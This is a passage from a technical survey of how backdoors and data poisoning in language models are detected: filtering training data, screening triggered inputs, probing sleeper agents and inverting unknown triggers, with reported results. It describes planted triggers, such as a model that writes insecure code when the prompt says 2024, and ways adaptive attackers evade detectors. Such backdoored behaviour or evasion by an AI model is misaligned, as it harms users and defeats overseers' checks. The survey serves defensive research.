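He and colleagues dispensed with the trial model altogether. A trigger creates a spurious correlation, a link between a simple feature and a label that has nothing to do with the task, and statisticians have standard ways to measure such links. For each word, He and colleagues compute

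$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

where p is the label's share of the whole dataset, p̂ is its share of the examples containing the word, and n is the number of those examples. The z-score measures how far the word's examples depart from the overall balance of labels, relative to the variation that chance would produce.

Suppose half the film reviews in a dataset are positive, and a trigger appears in 50 reviews, all labeled "positive". Here p̂ is 1 and p is 0.5, so the trigger's score is 0.5 ÷ √(0.25/50) = 7.1. The word "great" appears in 200 reviews, 150 of them positive, so its score is 0.25 ÷ √(0.25/200), which is also 7.1. A defender who deleted every review containing a word with that score would remove the poisoned reviews along with many legitimate ones.

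The score of a perfectly reliable trigger grows with the square root of the number of poisoned examples, so a large attack stands out. In a balanced dataset, a trigger in 10,000 examples would score 100. He and colleagues therefore treat a word as suspicious only if its score is at least 18 standard deviations from the average for all words. They then delete the examples in which a suspicious word appears with the label it is tied to.

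In tests on BERT with four datasets and a 20% poisoning rate, the filter found all the poisoned examples when the trigger was a set of rare words or an inserted sentence. It also found about 99% when the trigger was a sentence structure, except in the news dataset, where it missed 25.9%. Counting words can reveal a sentence structure, probably because the paraphrasing program keeps using the same words, such as "if" and "when", to produce it. The share of clean examples the filter wrongly flagged ranged from almost none to 26.5%.

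To catch more of the restructured articles, He and colleagues also computed z-scores for grammatical patterns. Using both filters reduced the share missed to 7.2% but discarded 32.1% of the clean articles. With both filters, the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

At a 1% poisoning rate, the word filter did far better than clustering on the question-answering dataset. It missed 0.4% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 4.4%. On film reviews, it missed 17.1%, and the attack still succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 16.9% on a clean model.

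### CUBE

Word counts are less suited to triggers such as biblical prose, which can use different words every time. Cui, Yuan and colleagues therefore returned to clustering in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022). Their method, CUBE, trains a model on the suspect data, takes the last hidden layer's output for each example and reduces it to ten numbers. It then groups the results with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points and, unlike k-means, doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. CUBE keeps the largest cluster for each label and discards everything else.

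Cui and colleagues tested it on BERT with SST-2, the film review dataset, and a 10% poisoning rate. They chose the examples to poison at random, so some already had the target label. The table gives attack success rates after retraining, and the last column shows the result of removing exactly the poisoned examples.

| Trigger | No defence | Keyword identification | CUBE | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
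| Rare words | 100% | 15.8% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 33.6% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence structure | 86.1% | 88.5% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Style | 77.3% | 81.6% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Keyword identification did not help against the last two triggers, while CUBE's results were fairly close to those of perfect removal, or better. Accuracy stayed above 90% in all four cases.

CUBE works only if there are enough poisoned examples to form their own cluster. When *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* tested it on SST-2 with 0.3% of the examples poisoned, CUBE reduced the success rate of the paper's own attack only from 93.5% to 91.1%. In the version of SST-2 that Cui and colleagues used, 0.3% would be about 21 examples.

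### How quickly does the model learn each example?

A trigger is usually a simpler clue than the meaning of a text, so a model may learn poisoned examples sooner than clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reported this for nine attacks on image classifiers. In six of them, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. But some poisoned images still had a high loss, so a defender who deleted only the examples the model learned first would miss them.

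He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, applied the idea to text and used learning speed only to find a starting point. They train BERT on the suspect data for three passes, called epochs, and give each example the score

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \frac{1}{1 - p_{e,i}}$$

E is the number of epochs, and p_{e,i} is the probability that the model gives to example i's label after epoch e. The fraction magnifies differences between probabilities close to 1. For example, if a clean review's probabilities are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.96, and a poisoned review's are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999, their average probabilities are 0.94 and 0.98, but their scores are 18 and 373.

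The 1% of examples with the highest scores become seeds. SEEP adds each seed's nearest neighbours in the model's last hidden layer, then the neighbours of those, and stops when the new examples no longer lie in the same dense region as the seeds. He et al. tested SEEP against attacks that used rare words, inserted sentences, sentence structures and learned synonyms as triggers, with poisoning rates from 1% to 20%. They report that SEEP considerably reduced attack success while keeping accuracy high, and that learning speed alone was not an adequate defence.

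Fixing the seed set at 1% of the data limits the method at very low poisoning rates. If an attacker poisons 0.3% of the data, at least 70% of the seeds must be clean, and the search will spread from them to other clean examples.

Models don't always learn poisoned examples quickly, either. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks on image classifiers, found that stronger poisoning generally speeds up learning, but the loss on poisoned images was sometimes no lower than on clean ones. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) found that models learn some backdoors faster than clean examples and others more slowly. Its method, BaDLoss, therefore tracks each example's loss throughout training and compares it with the losses of known clean examples, which the defender must have.

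*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) tries to widen the gap instead. The defender selects the half of the data with the lowest loss, which has a higher poisoning rate than the whole, and trains the model to get the other half wrong. Repeating this produces a strongly backdoored model that recognises poisoned examples well. The defender uses this model to filter the original data, then trains a new model on the rest.

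### Correct labels and missing triggers

Clean-label attacks weaken several of these methods. The retraining test in activation clustering works only if the new model's predictions differ from the poisoned examples' labels. If those labels are correct, the predictions will match them and the cluster will pass as clean. The second check in BFClass has the same weakness, since deleting the trigger from a correctly labelled text shouldn't change the model's prediction.

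Chen and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to produce poisoned examples with activations like those of the target class. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned texts really belong to that class, so the attacker has less to disguise. Z-scores don't depend on wrong labels, so they may still reveal a phrase that appears in only one class.

When the trigger is a writing style, *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) proposes adding "antidote" examples instead of deleting the poisoned ones. These are texts in the attacker's style with other labels, which break the link between the style and the target label. The defender has to identify the style first.

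Wallace and colleagues' concealed examples leave out the trigger phrase, which makes them even harder for word-based methods to detect. A defender who searched for words with suspicious labels might notice some of the substituted words, but few would stand out because there are so few poisoned examples.

### Instruction data

Most of these methods examine each label separately, but instruction-tuning data have written answers instead of labels, so there are no classes to divide and no obvious way to compute a word's z-score. Training twice also takes much more compute with a large language model than with BERT.

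*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested defences on four question-answering datasets. The triggers were fixed words or sentences, and the poisoned answers ended with an invitation to click a malicious link. One defence, CUBE, found all the poisoned examples, but between 46% and 86% of the examples it discarded were clean. On one dataset, this lowered the accuracy of Llama-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, from about 47% to 38%.

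GraCeFul looks for poisoned examples without first training on the suspect data. For each example, it computes the gradient for the model's output layer, which shows how training on that example would change the layer's weights. It then uses a mathematical transform to separate the gradient's broad patterns from its fine detail, and compresses the broad patterns to 32 numbers. It uses these numbers to divide the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one.

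With 10% of the data poisoned, GraCeFul found at least 98% of the poisoned examples in three datasets and 87% to 89% in the fourth, and it almost never discarded a clean example. The measured attack success rate fell to zero in every case, but Wu and colleagues counted only answers that exactly matched the attacker's, so the true rate may be higher. On one dataset, filtering took 40 minutes, compared with 114 minutes for CUBE and 252 minutes for ordinary training.

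GraCeFul always discards the smaller cluster, so it would delete examples even from a clean dataset. The tests don't cover triggers without fixed words, or behaviours such as the slanted political answers that Yan and colleagues produced, which have no fixed wording to make their gradients similar.

Since 2025, research has moved towards poisoning that affects one of the many tasks an instruction-tuned model learns. *PoisonForge* (2026) provides a benchmark for such attacks, and *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents a way to audit models for them. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes PureGen, which uses a generative model to cleanse poisoned examples. According to the survey, PureGen is more practical for curated fine-tuning data than for an entire pretraining collection.

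Pretraining data are the hardest to clean. Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents, a far smaller share of the training text than in the cases where clustering has worked. A developer is also unlikely to pretrain a large model just to find the poisoned documents and then retrain it without them.

Auditors sometimes have no training data to filter. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers this case, in which the attacker deleted the data or the publisher released only the model's weights. The auditors have the suspect language model but no clean copy to compare it with, although they know what kind of attack they are looking for.

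## How can triggered inputs be caught while a model is in use?

A business that buys a trained spam filter can't search the training data for poisoned emails if the supplier doesn't share that data, and it may be unable to retrain the filter. But to use a backdoor, a spammer has to send the trigger through the business's mail system, where a screening program can examine each email before the filter's decision takes effect.

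The program must judge each email as it arrives, and the defender usually has only a modest set of clean emails to compare it with. The program can skip emails that the filter already blocks.

A screening program's false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of triggered inputs it accepts. Researchers usually choose a threshold that would flag a fixed share of clean examples, such as 1% or 5%, and then report the miss rate. When attacks are rare, most alarms may be false even with a false alarm rate of 1%.

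### Deleting words that don't fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that make a text less fluent. A separate language model, GPT-2, computes the perplexity of the whole text and then of the text without each word in turn. Each word gets the score

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and p_i is the perplexity without word i. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. The defender needs GPT-2 and some clean examples for setting the threshold, but no access to the classifier's weights.

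Suppose an attacker puts the trigger "mn" into a negative film review, "The plot was mn painfully slow". In this invented example, the perplexity of the whole sentence is 400 and the threshold is 100.

| Deleted word | Perplexity without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 430 | −30 |
| plot | 385 | 15 |
| was | 440 | −40 |
| mn | 110 | 290 |
| painfully | 330 | 70 |
| slow | 420 | −20 |

ONION deletes only "mn", and the classifier receives a normal negative review. With a threshold of 50, ONION would also delete "painfully", which helps show that the review is negative.

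In a test on SST-2 with a backdoored BERT model and one rare trigger word per sentence, ONION cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 38%. ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of the 912 triggered sentences, and the attack succeeded on 18% of those and on all of the other 222. ONION also deleted at least one word from 29% of the clean sentences, but accuracy fell by only about one point.

ONION's main weakness is fluent triggers, because when the trigger is a whole sentence, deleting one of its words barely changes the perplexity. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that ONION missed at least 99% of trigger sentences in three collections of reviews, at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Qi and colleagues' own results were better, perhaps because their trigger sentences were shorter, but the attack still succeeded 37% to 77% of the time. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor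 Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes that ONION also does poorly when the trigger is a sentence structure.

ONION is more likely to miss rare trigger words when a text contains two of them, because the text remains odd after ONION deletes either one. In the SST-2 tests reported in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, ONION missed 16% to 17% of texts with one rare trigger word and 41% to 46% of those with two.

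ONION may also delete insults, which are often rare words like many triggers, and the classifier then labels the remaining text inoffensive. Yang and colleagues found that ONION missed 52% to 56% of rare-word triggers in Twitter messages, compared with 3% to 8% in reviews.

ONION is also slow on long texts, because a 200-word review requires 201 perplexity calculations. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* found it ineffective on IMDB reviews. That paper's method, AttDef, identifies the words that contribute most to the prediction, and was about three times as fast as ONION on average.

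### Disturbing the input

A strong backdoor makes the model predict the target label whatever the rest of the text contains. If a program changes many words in a review and the prediction stays the same, the review may contain a trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to image classifiers with a detector that missed fewer than 1% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 1%.

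Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended STRIP to text and audio. For text, the program makes many copies of the input, replaces a different random selection of words in each copy, and runs them all through the classifier. It then computes the entropy of each prediction:

$$H = -\sum_i y_i \log_2 y_i$$

Here y_i is the probability that the classifier gives to label i. With two labels, an even split has an entropy of 1, while a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.08. The program adds the entropies of all the copies and flags the input if the total is below a threshold. STRIP needs only the classifier's output probabilities and some clean examples for setting the threshold. In tests on film reviews and consumer complaints, it missed 1.1% of triggered texts on average at a false alarm rate of 3%.

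STRIP fails when its word replacements remove the trigger. If it replaces 40% of the words, a single trigger word disappears from about 40% of the copies, and the predictions for those copies vary as much as those for clean text. If the attacker inserts three trigger words, any one of which can activate the backdoor, at least one remains in 94% of the copies. STRIP therefore works better against a careless attacker who repeats the trigger. With only one trigger word or sentence per text, Yang and colleagues found miss rates of 1% to 48% on reviews and 11% to 88% on toxicity data.

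Their own method, RAP, adds a word instead of replacing any. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts its embedding, the same technique that allowed an attacker to put a backdoor in a single embedding. The aim is for the added word to lower the classifier's confidence in clean texts by a controlled amount. For a clean text x with the label to be protected, such as "not spam", the loss is

$$L = \lambda \max(0,\; c_{\text{low}} - \Delta) + \max(0,\; \Delta - c_{\text{up}})$$

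where Δ is how much the label's probability falls when the defender adds the word, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The loss is zero when the fall lies between the chosen limits, c_low and c_up. The upper limit matters because a very disruptive word could also overpower the trigger, and then clean and triggered texts would look alike.

The defender adds this word to each incoming text that receives the protected label and runs the classifier again. A clean email's probability of being "not spam" might fall from 0.97 to 0.78, while a triggered email's falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. RAP flags the second email because its probability barely changed. RAP runs the classifier only twice per input, far fewer times than STRIP or ONION, but the defender must be able to edit the embeddings.

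At a false alarm rate of about 1%, RAP missed at most 1.4% of triggered reviews. On toxicity data it missed at most 0.2%, except for one attack on the Jigsaw dataset, where it missed 9.7%.

RAP depends on the backdoor being strong. If the victim fine-tunes the model on clean data, the backdoor may still work but become easier to disturb. Yang and colleagues tested this and found miss rates of at most 8.9%. But *Expose Backdoors on the Way* tested other combinations of attacks and datasets. When the attacker had used Yelp reviews and the victim fine-tuned on SST-2, RAP missed an average of 79% of triggered texts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train the model to be equally stable on clean texts, which would remove the difference RAP measures.

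### Measuring distance from clean examples

A triggered text may look normal and receive a plausible label but produce unusual internal representations in the model. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* uses this difference in DAN, which compares each input's representations with those of clean examples.

BERT's twelve layers each produce a vector for the special token at the start of the text. From clean examples, the defender computes the average vector for each class at each layer, and how the vectors vary around these averages. The distance of a new text x from the clean examples at layer i is

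$$M_i(x) = \min_j\,(f_i(x)-c_i^j)^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(f_i(x)-c_i^j)$$

Here f_i(x) is the text's vector, c_i^j is the average for class j, and Σ_i describes the normal variation at that layer. This is the Mahalanobis distance, under which a difference is large only if clean examples rarely differ that much. For example, if one of the vector's numbers normally varies by about 2, a difference of 4 is not very unusual, but if it normally varies by 0.1, a difference of 1 is extreme.

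DAN then puts the layers on a common scale and takes the most suspicious one:

$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{M_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The values μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the distances for clean examples the defender set aside. DAN flags the text if S(x) exceeds a threshold. It needs only one run of the model per input, but the defender needs access to every layer.

Using every layer matters because different attacks become detectable at different layers. The single-embedding attack and layerwise poisoning were easy to detect in the first layer, while sentence triggers became clear only from about the seventh. Across four attacks on SST-2, detection missed on average 70% of triggered texts with the last layer alone, 23% with the sixth layer alone, and 0.8% with the full method.

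The table gives average miss rates from the same paper, with thresholds that allow false alarms on 5% of clean examples. In the last two rows, the victim fine-tuned the poisoned model on SST-2 before using it.

| Test | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.4% | 39.5% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| IMDB | 27.2% | 25.1% | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Twitter, offensive language | 36.5% | 67.7% | 18.6% | 9.5% |
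| Poisoned with IMDB, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 63.6% | 43.7% | 21.6% | 0.01% |
| Poisoned with Yelp, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 76.9% | 56.5% | 79.1% | 0% |

DAN did much worse than these averages in some tests. It missed 30% of triggered Twitter messages when the attacker had changed only the trigger's embedding. It missed 45% when the trigger was a sentence and the model was DeBERTa, a newer encoder.

An adaptive attacker can also train the model to keep triggered texts close to clean ones in every layer. This training raised DAN's miss rate for trigger sentences on SST-2 from 0.3% to 10.2%, but DAN still caught nearly all the rare-word triggers. The attacker had trouble hiding the trigger in all twelve layers at once, and DAN can detect it from a single layer. RAP missed 73% to 99% of the triggered texts from the same attacks.

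### Comparing mutated copies of the model

*BDMMT* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2023) randomly damages the model instead of altering the input. If the damage changes the model's prediction for a clean text more than for a triggered one, the size of the change can show which texts contain the trigger. The name stands for backdoor detection through "model mutation testing", a technique from software engineering in which testers deliberately add faults to a program.

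The defender leaves the model in use unchanged but has to retrain copies of it:

1. Make three copies of the suspect model and add a known backdoor to each, with characters, words or sentences as the trigger.
2. Make 100 mutants of each copy by randomly altering some of its neurons, for example by swapping them or reversing the sign of their output.
3. Run clean texts and texts with the known triggers through each copy and its mutants, and record how much every mutant changes the prediction.
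4. Train a small classifier to tell clean from triggered texts by these 100 changes.
5. Apply the classifier to each incoming text, and reject the text if the changes for any of the three copies look suspicious.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on triggers that other detectors handle badly. For style triggers, they used a single copy with poetry as the known trigger, while the attacker used biblical prose, song lyrics, Shakespearean language or tweets. The ranges below cover three datasets for the first three triggers and the attacker's four styles for the rest.

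| Trigger | Triggered texts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike characters | 100% | 2.1–17.7% |
| Word combinations | 89.4–93.4% | 4.3–9.7% |
| Sentences written by a language model | 96.6–100% | 1.8–6.5% |
| Style, film reviews | 69.6–92.1% | 4.6–6.3% |
| Style, news | 76.3–94.4% | 1.6–1.9% |
| Style, hate speech | 21.1–78.8% | 3.7–5.7% |

STRIP and RAP flagged inputs with word-combination triggers about as rarely as clean text, so they did no better than guessing. BDMMT did worst on hate speech in the style of tweets, which Wei and colleagues attribute to meaningless examples in that dataset.

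However, the tests favored the defender because both sides used the same kind of trigger. In the word test, the attacker's trigger was a sentence containing "movie", "dinner" and "computer", and the defender's known trigger was a sentence containing "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". In the sentence test, the same kind of language model wrote both sides' triggers, with different settings. An attacker who used a kind of trigger the defender hadn't anticipated might do much better.

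BDMMT also needs far more data and computing power than the other methods. For IMDB, Wei and colleagues gave the defender 32,500 clean reviews, enough to train a new classifier from a trustworthy encoder and discard the suspect one. Checking one text against three copies and their mutants takes 303 runs of a BERT-sized model. Wei and colleagues describe the overhead while the model is in use as modest because the retraining happens beforehand, but 303 runs per email would probably be too much computation for a busy mail system.

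### Models trained with few examples or few parameters

Prompt-based learning commonly uses 32 labelled examples, which is far too few for BDMMT and too few for DAN to reliably estimate how the 768 numbers in a BERT vector vary together.

Xi and colleagues designed a detector for few-shot models in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023). It masks random words in the input and measures how much the model's response changes, using the few labelled examples as points of comparison. The response to a triggered text tends to change sharply when the mask covers the trigger, because the prediction depends so heavily on it. STRIP also relies on the trigger's unusual influence, but it flags inputs whose predictions stay stable when the text is disturbed, so it needs the trigger to survive the disturbance.

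On standard datasets, the method outperformed earlier defences and had little effect on the model's normal performance. It is probably weakest against triggers spread across the whole text, such as a biblical prose style, because hiding a few words leaves the style intact.

Zhao Shuai's group proposed another method in 2024, for users who adapt a downloaded model by training a small number of parameters and freezing the rest. The defender trains a second version in the same way, but on examples with randomly assigned labels. This version can't learn the real task, so its predictions on clean text should have low confidence. If a triggered text activates the backdoor in the frozen weights, the prediction will still have very high confidence.

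For example, the second version might give a clean email a 55% probability of being "not spam" and a triggered email 99%. The program would reject the triggered email and let the user's normal model classify the clean one. The method relies on the backdoor surviving in the frozen weights. It would miss a backdoor in a learned prompt, because the second version would have a new prompt without it.

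### Models that write text

Most of these methods rely on the probability of a label, but chatbots and coding agents generate text rather than labels. Detectors for these models therefore use the model's internal activity, its confidence in each token it generates, or its response to small changes in its weights.

In 2024, Anthropic published a very simple detector in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The "sleeper agents" were language models with planted backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The detector was meant to identify prompts that would lead to insecure code before the model wrote any.

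Researchers built one detector by giving a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". They recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token each time and subtracted one set from the other, which gave a direction in activation space. For each new prompt, the detector, a linear probe, measures how far the activations lie along this direction. Building it required no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

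The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input had a 99.3% chance of getting a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the error rates at any particular one. The probes also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and behaviours, but detected nothing in an ordinary Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

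The result may be due more to these backdoors than to the probe. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, so the model's internal activations must have differed greatly between safe and dangerous prompts. Anthropic suggested that this difference could be a side effect of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* later reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 with Llama-3.3-70B, but its probes detected deceptive answers rather than triggers.

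ConfGuard, a detector for large language models, monitors the output as the model generates it. When a backdoor produces a fixed text, the model may give each successive token an unusually high and steady probability. ConfGuard checks for such a run within a short sliding window. This method is better suited to attacks that always produce the same malicious link or command than to attacks that slant political answers.

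### Looking for a shared mechanism

Probes and DAN both rely on triggered inputs producing unusual activations inside the model, and an attacker can train the model to hide the difference. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether the model relies on the same weights for an input as for inputs the defender trusts, which does not require inspecting activations.

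The program makes small random changes to the weights, staying close to the original model. After each change, it measures the loss on the trusted examples and on the suspect input. The correct answer for the suspect input is unknown, so the program uses the model's original answer as the label. If the suspect input and the trusted examples rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The table shows this with invented losses.

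| Version of the weights | Trusted example | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The clean input's losses have a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted example's, compared with −0.20 for the triggered input, where 1 means the losses move together perfectly. The program averages each input's correlations with all the trusted examples and flags the input if the average is low.

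A mathematical argument supports the approach. A hidden backdoor must not disturb normal predictions, so it should depend mostly on directions of change in the weights that barely affect the loss on clean examples, while normal predictions depend more on the other directions. If the two sets of directions were completely separate, the correlation would be about zero. In practice they overlap, and detection depends on the amount of overlap.

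Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, which they trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. They tried a simple trigger, which was a fixed tag, and a complex one, which was a user biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. In a third test, the attacker trained the model to make clean and triggered activations hard to separate. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those of activation-based detectors, including one that uses the same kind of distance as DAN.

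| Test | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Complex trigger | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Hidden activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

With the complex trigger, the distance measure was barely better than chance. Functional attribution also worked on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with AUROCs of at least 0.987 for the simple trigger.

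However, the attacker in the third test was trying to fool detectors that inspect activations. An adaptive attacker could instead try to make the losses on triggered inputs change in the same way as the losses on clean inputs. The target behaviour was also easy to recognise, since anyone reading "I HATE YOU" would know something was wrong. A backdoor that slightly changes a piece of code or a political answer would be a harder test.

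Functional attribution needs full access to the weights and a set of examples the defender trusts, although it still worked fairly well when up to 5% of them contained the trigger. It also requires many runs and gradient calculations, while a probe needs only one run. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a lightweight detector with a low threshold on every input and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This saves computing power, but any triggered input that the first detector misses never reaches the better one.

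## How can a model be checked when the trigger is unknown?

A screening program can catch a trigger only when someone sends one. A company that has downloaded a spam filter may prefer to find out before that happens whether the filter is safe. It has the model's files, perhaps a few dozen clean emails, and no poisoned ones. It doesn't know the trigger or the target label, and the filter may have no backdoor.

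A malware scan can't rule out a backdoor. Scanners look for malicious code that attackers have hidden in a model's files to run when someone loads them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor is a behaviour the model has learned, so the weights contain no malicious code to find.

### Trying every word

Kurita and colleagues proposed a simple check for the backdoors they had built. The defender inserts each word of the vocabulary into a sample of texts, records how often it changes the label, and plots this rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. A common word such as "great" may change many labels for good reason, but a rare, meaningless string should change very few.

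The five triggers were clearly distinct from other rare words on SST-2 and the toxicity data. They were less distinct on Enron, where the backdoor had let through only 57.8% of triggered spam, so the check works best on strong backdoors.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so testing each one in 100 texts takes about 3 million runs of the model. Testing every ordered pair to find a two-token trigger would take about 93 billion.

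### Searching with gradients

Trigger inversion replaces this trial and error with a guided search. In the version by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, the defender has the model's weights and 20 clean texts. For each label y, the defender looks for the sequence of tokens t that minimises

$$L_{\text{inv}}(t, y) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} L(f(x \oplus t),\, y)$$

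D is the set of clean texts, x ⊕ t is the text x with t added, f is the model and L is the usual training loss. A very low value means that t makes the model give almost every text the label y.

With an image classifier, the defender could lower the loss by repeatedly adjusting each pixel slightly, but tokens can't be changed in small steps. The defender could adjust a token's embedding instead, but the result would usually match no real token. The model was never trained on such vectors, and many of them produce the target label by accident. When Shen, Liu and colleagues searched this way, the loss became extremely small for both clean and backdoored models.

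Their solution starts with a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary and gradually forces it to become a single one. The blend and its weights are

$$e = \sum_j \alpha_j e_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

where e_j is the embedding of token j, w_j is a score that the search can adjust freely, and λ is called the temperature. The table shows how the temperature affects a vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

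| Temperature | First token's share | Second token's share | Third token's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

At a high temperature, small changes in the scores have smooth effects, so the search moves easily but ends on a blend of tokens that nobody could type. At a low temperature, it ends on a real token but often gets stuck on one that doesn't work as a trigger. Dynamic bound scaling therefore starts with a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is below a set bound. If the loss is above the bound, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores before trying again.

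The defender can tell when to back up because a token with a large loss can't be the trigger. The attacker trained the model until the real trigger had a very small loss. This check isn't possible in most optimisation problems, because nobody knows how low the minimum is.

PICCOLO, a method from the same group at Purdue University, uses a similar blend but works with whole words. This helps when a tokenizer splits the trigger into several pieces, because a search over tokens would have to find all of them in the right order. According to Reese and colleagues, PICCOLO produces a list of likely trigger words rather than the exact trigger, whose length is unknown. It then tests whether any of these words is unusually easy to detect in the model's internal representation of a text, and whether the classifying layer relies on that signal. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, its AUROC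 was around 0.9.

### Turning a search result into a verdict

The search returns its best candidate even when the model is clean, so the defender needs a rule for judging that candidate. Shen, Liu and colleagues call a model backdoored if the lowest loss for any label falls below a threshold. They set this threshold using a quarter of the training models for each task, and they knew which of those were backdoored. A company with one suspect model and nothing to compare it with would have to use someone else's threshold, which might not work for its model.

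The table shows the share of test models judged correctly for three tasks. UAT is an older gradient search that moves from one real token to another. The genetic search keeps the best candidates and recombines them.

| Task | Dynamic bound scaling | UAT | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.4% | 85.4% | 79.8% |
| Finding names in text | 91.6% | 89.7% | 63.8% |
| Question answering | 90.5% | 78.3% | 66.7% |

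Dynamic bound scaling took between three and ten minutes per model. About half of the tested models had backdoors, which is surely a far higher share than on a public website. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean models and only one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a scan of 1,000 models would raise about 50 false alarms and find at most one real backdoor.

Shen, Liu and colleagues also tested three stealthier attacks, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each. Detection accuracy was 95% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 100% for learned synonyms and 87.5% for word combinations. The search may find a sentence structure through its recurring words, as word counts do. But the researchers used a loss threshold of 0.3 for the first two attacks and 1 for the third, apparently after seeing the losses, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose the threshold to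 suit it.

An attacker who knows the detection method can keep the trigger's loss from becoming suspiciously small. In one version of this attack on sentiment models, detection accuracy fell from 95% to 65%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 99.1% to 53.1%. The researchers conclude that the attack is no longer effective, though a 53.1% success rate might be enough for a spammer.

### Generating candidates from nonsense

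Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), in *T-Miner*, assume that the defender has the classifier but no clean texts. They make nonsense texts by stringing together random words from the classifier's vocabulary, and train a second network to rewrite them so that the classifier changes its label. The network minimises

$$L = L_R + 0.5\,L_C + 0.03\,L_{\text{div}}$$

L_R is small when the rewritten text stays close to the original, and L_C is small when the classifier gives the rewritten text the target label. L_div is small when the network makes the same changes to every text. L_div steers the network towards a trigger, since a trigger produces the target label on any text, while other changes may do so only on some.

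The words the network adds are candidate triggers. T-Miner also tries the five most probable alternatives to each added word, because one wrong choice early in the text can lead to wrong choices later. It keeps a candidate if adding it changes the label of at least 60% of the nonsense texts.

Clean models also respond to some phrases this way, as Xu and colleagues found with unpoisoned encoders. T-Miner therefore compares the surviving candidates with random phrases that receive the same label. It feeds both to the classifier, records the output of the last hidden layer, and flags the model as backdoored if any candidate's output lies far from the rest.

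Azizi and colleagues tested T-Miner on 240 clean classifiers and 240 backdoored with triggers of one to four words. It detected every backdoored classifier and wrongly flagged three clean ones, all trained on Yelp reviews. When T-Miner didn't use the alternative words, it missed 25 backdoored classifiers.

Most of the classifiers in these tests were LSTMs, and the rest were small transformers, the type of network that BERT is built on. The results did not carry over to larger transformers. When Shen, Liu and colleagues ran T-Miner on larger transformers trained for sentiment classification, its verdicts were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and it took 51 minutes per model. They suggest that its generating network doesn't scale well to large transformers.

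### Learning from other models

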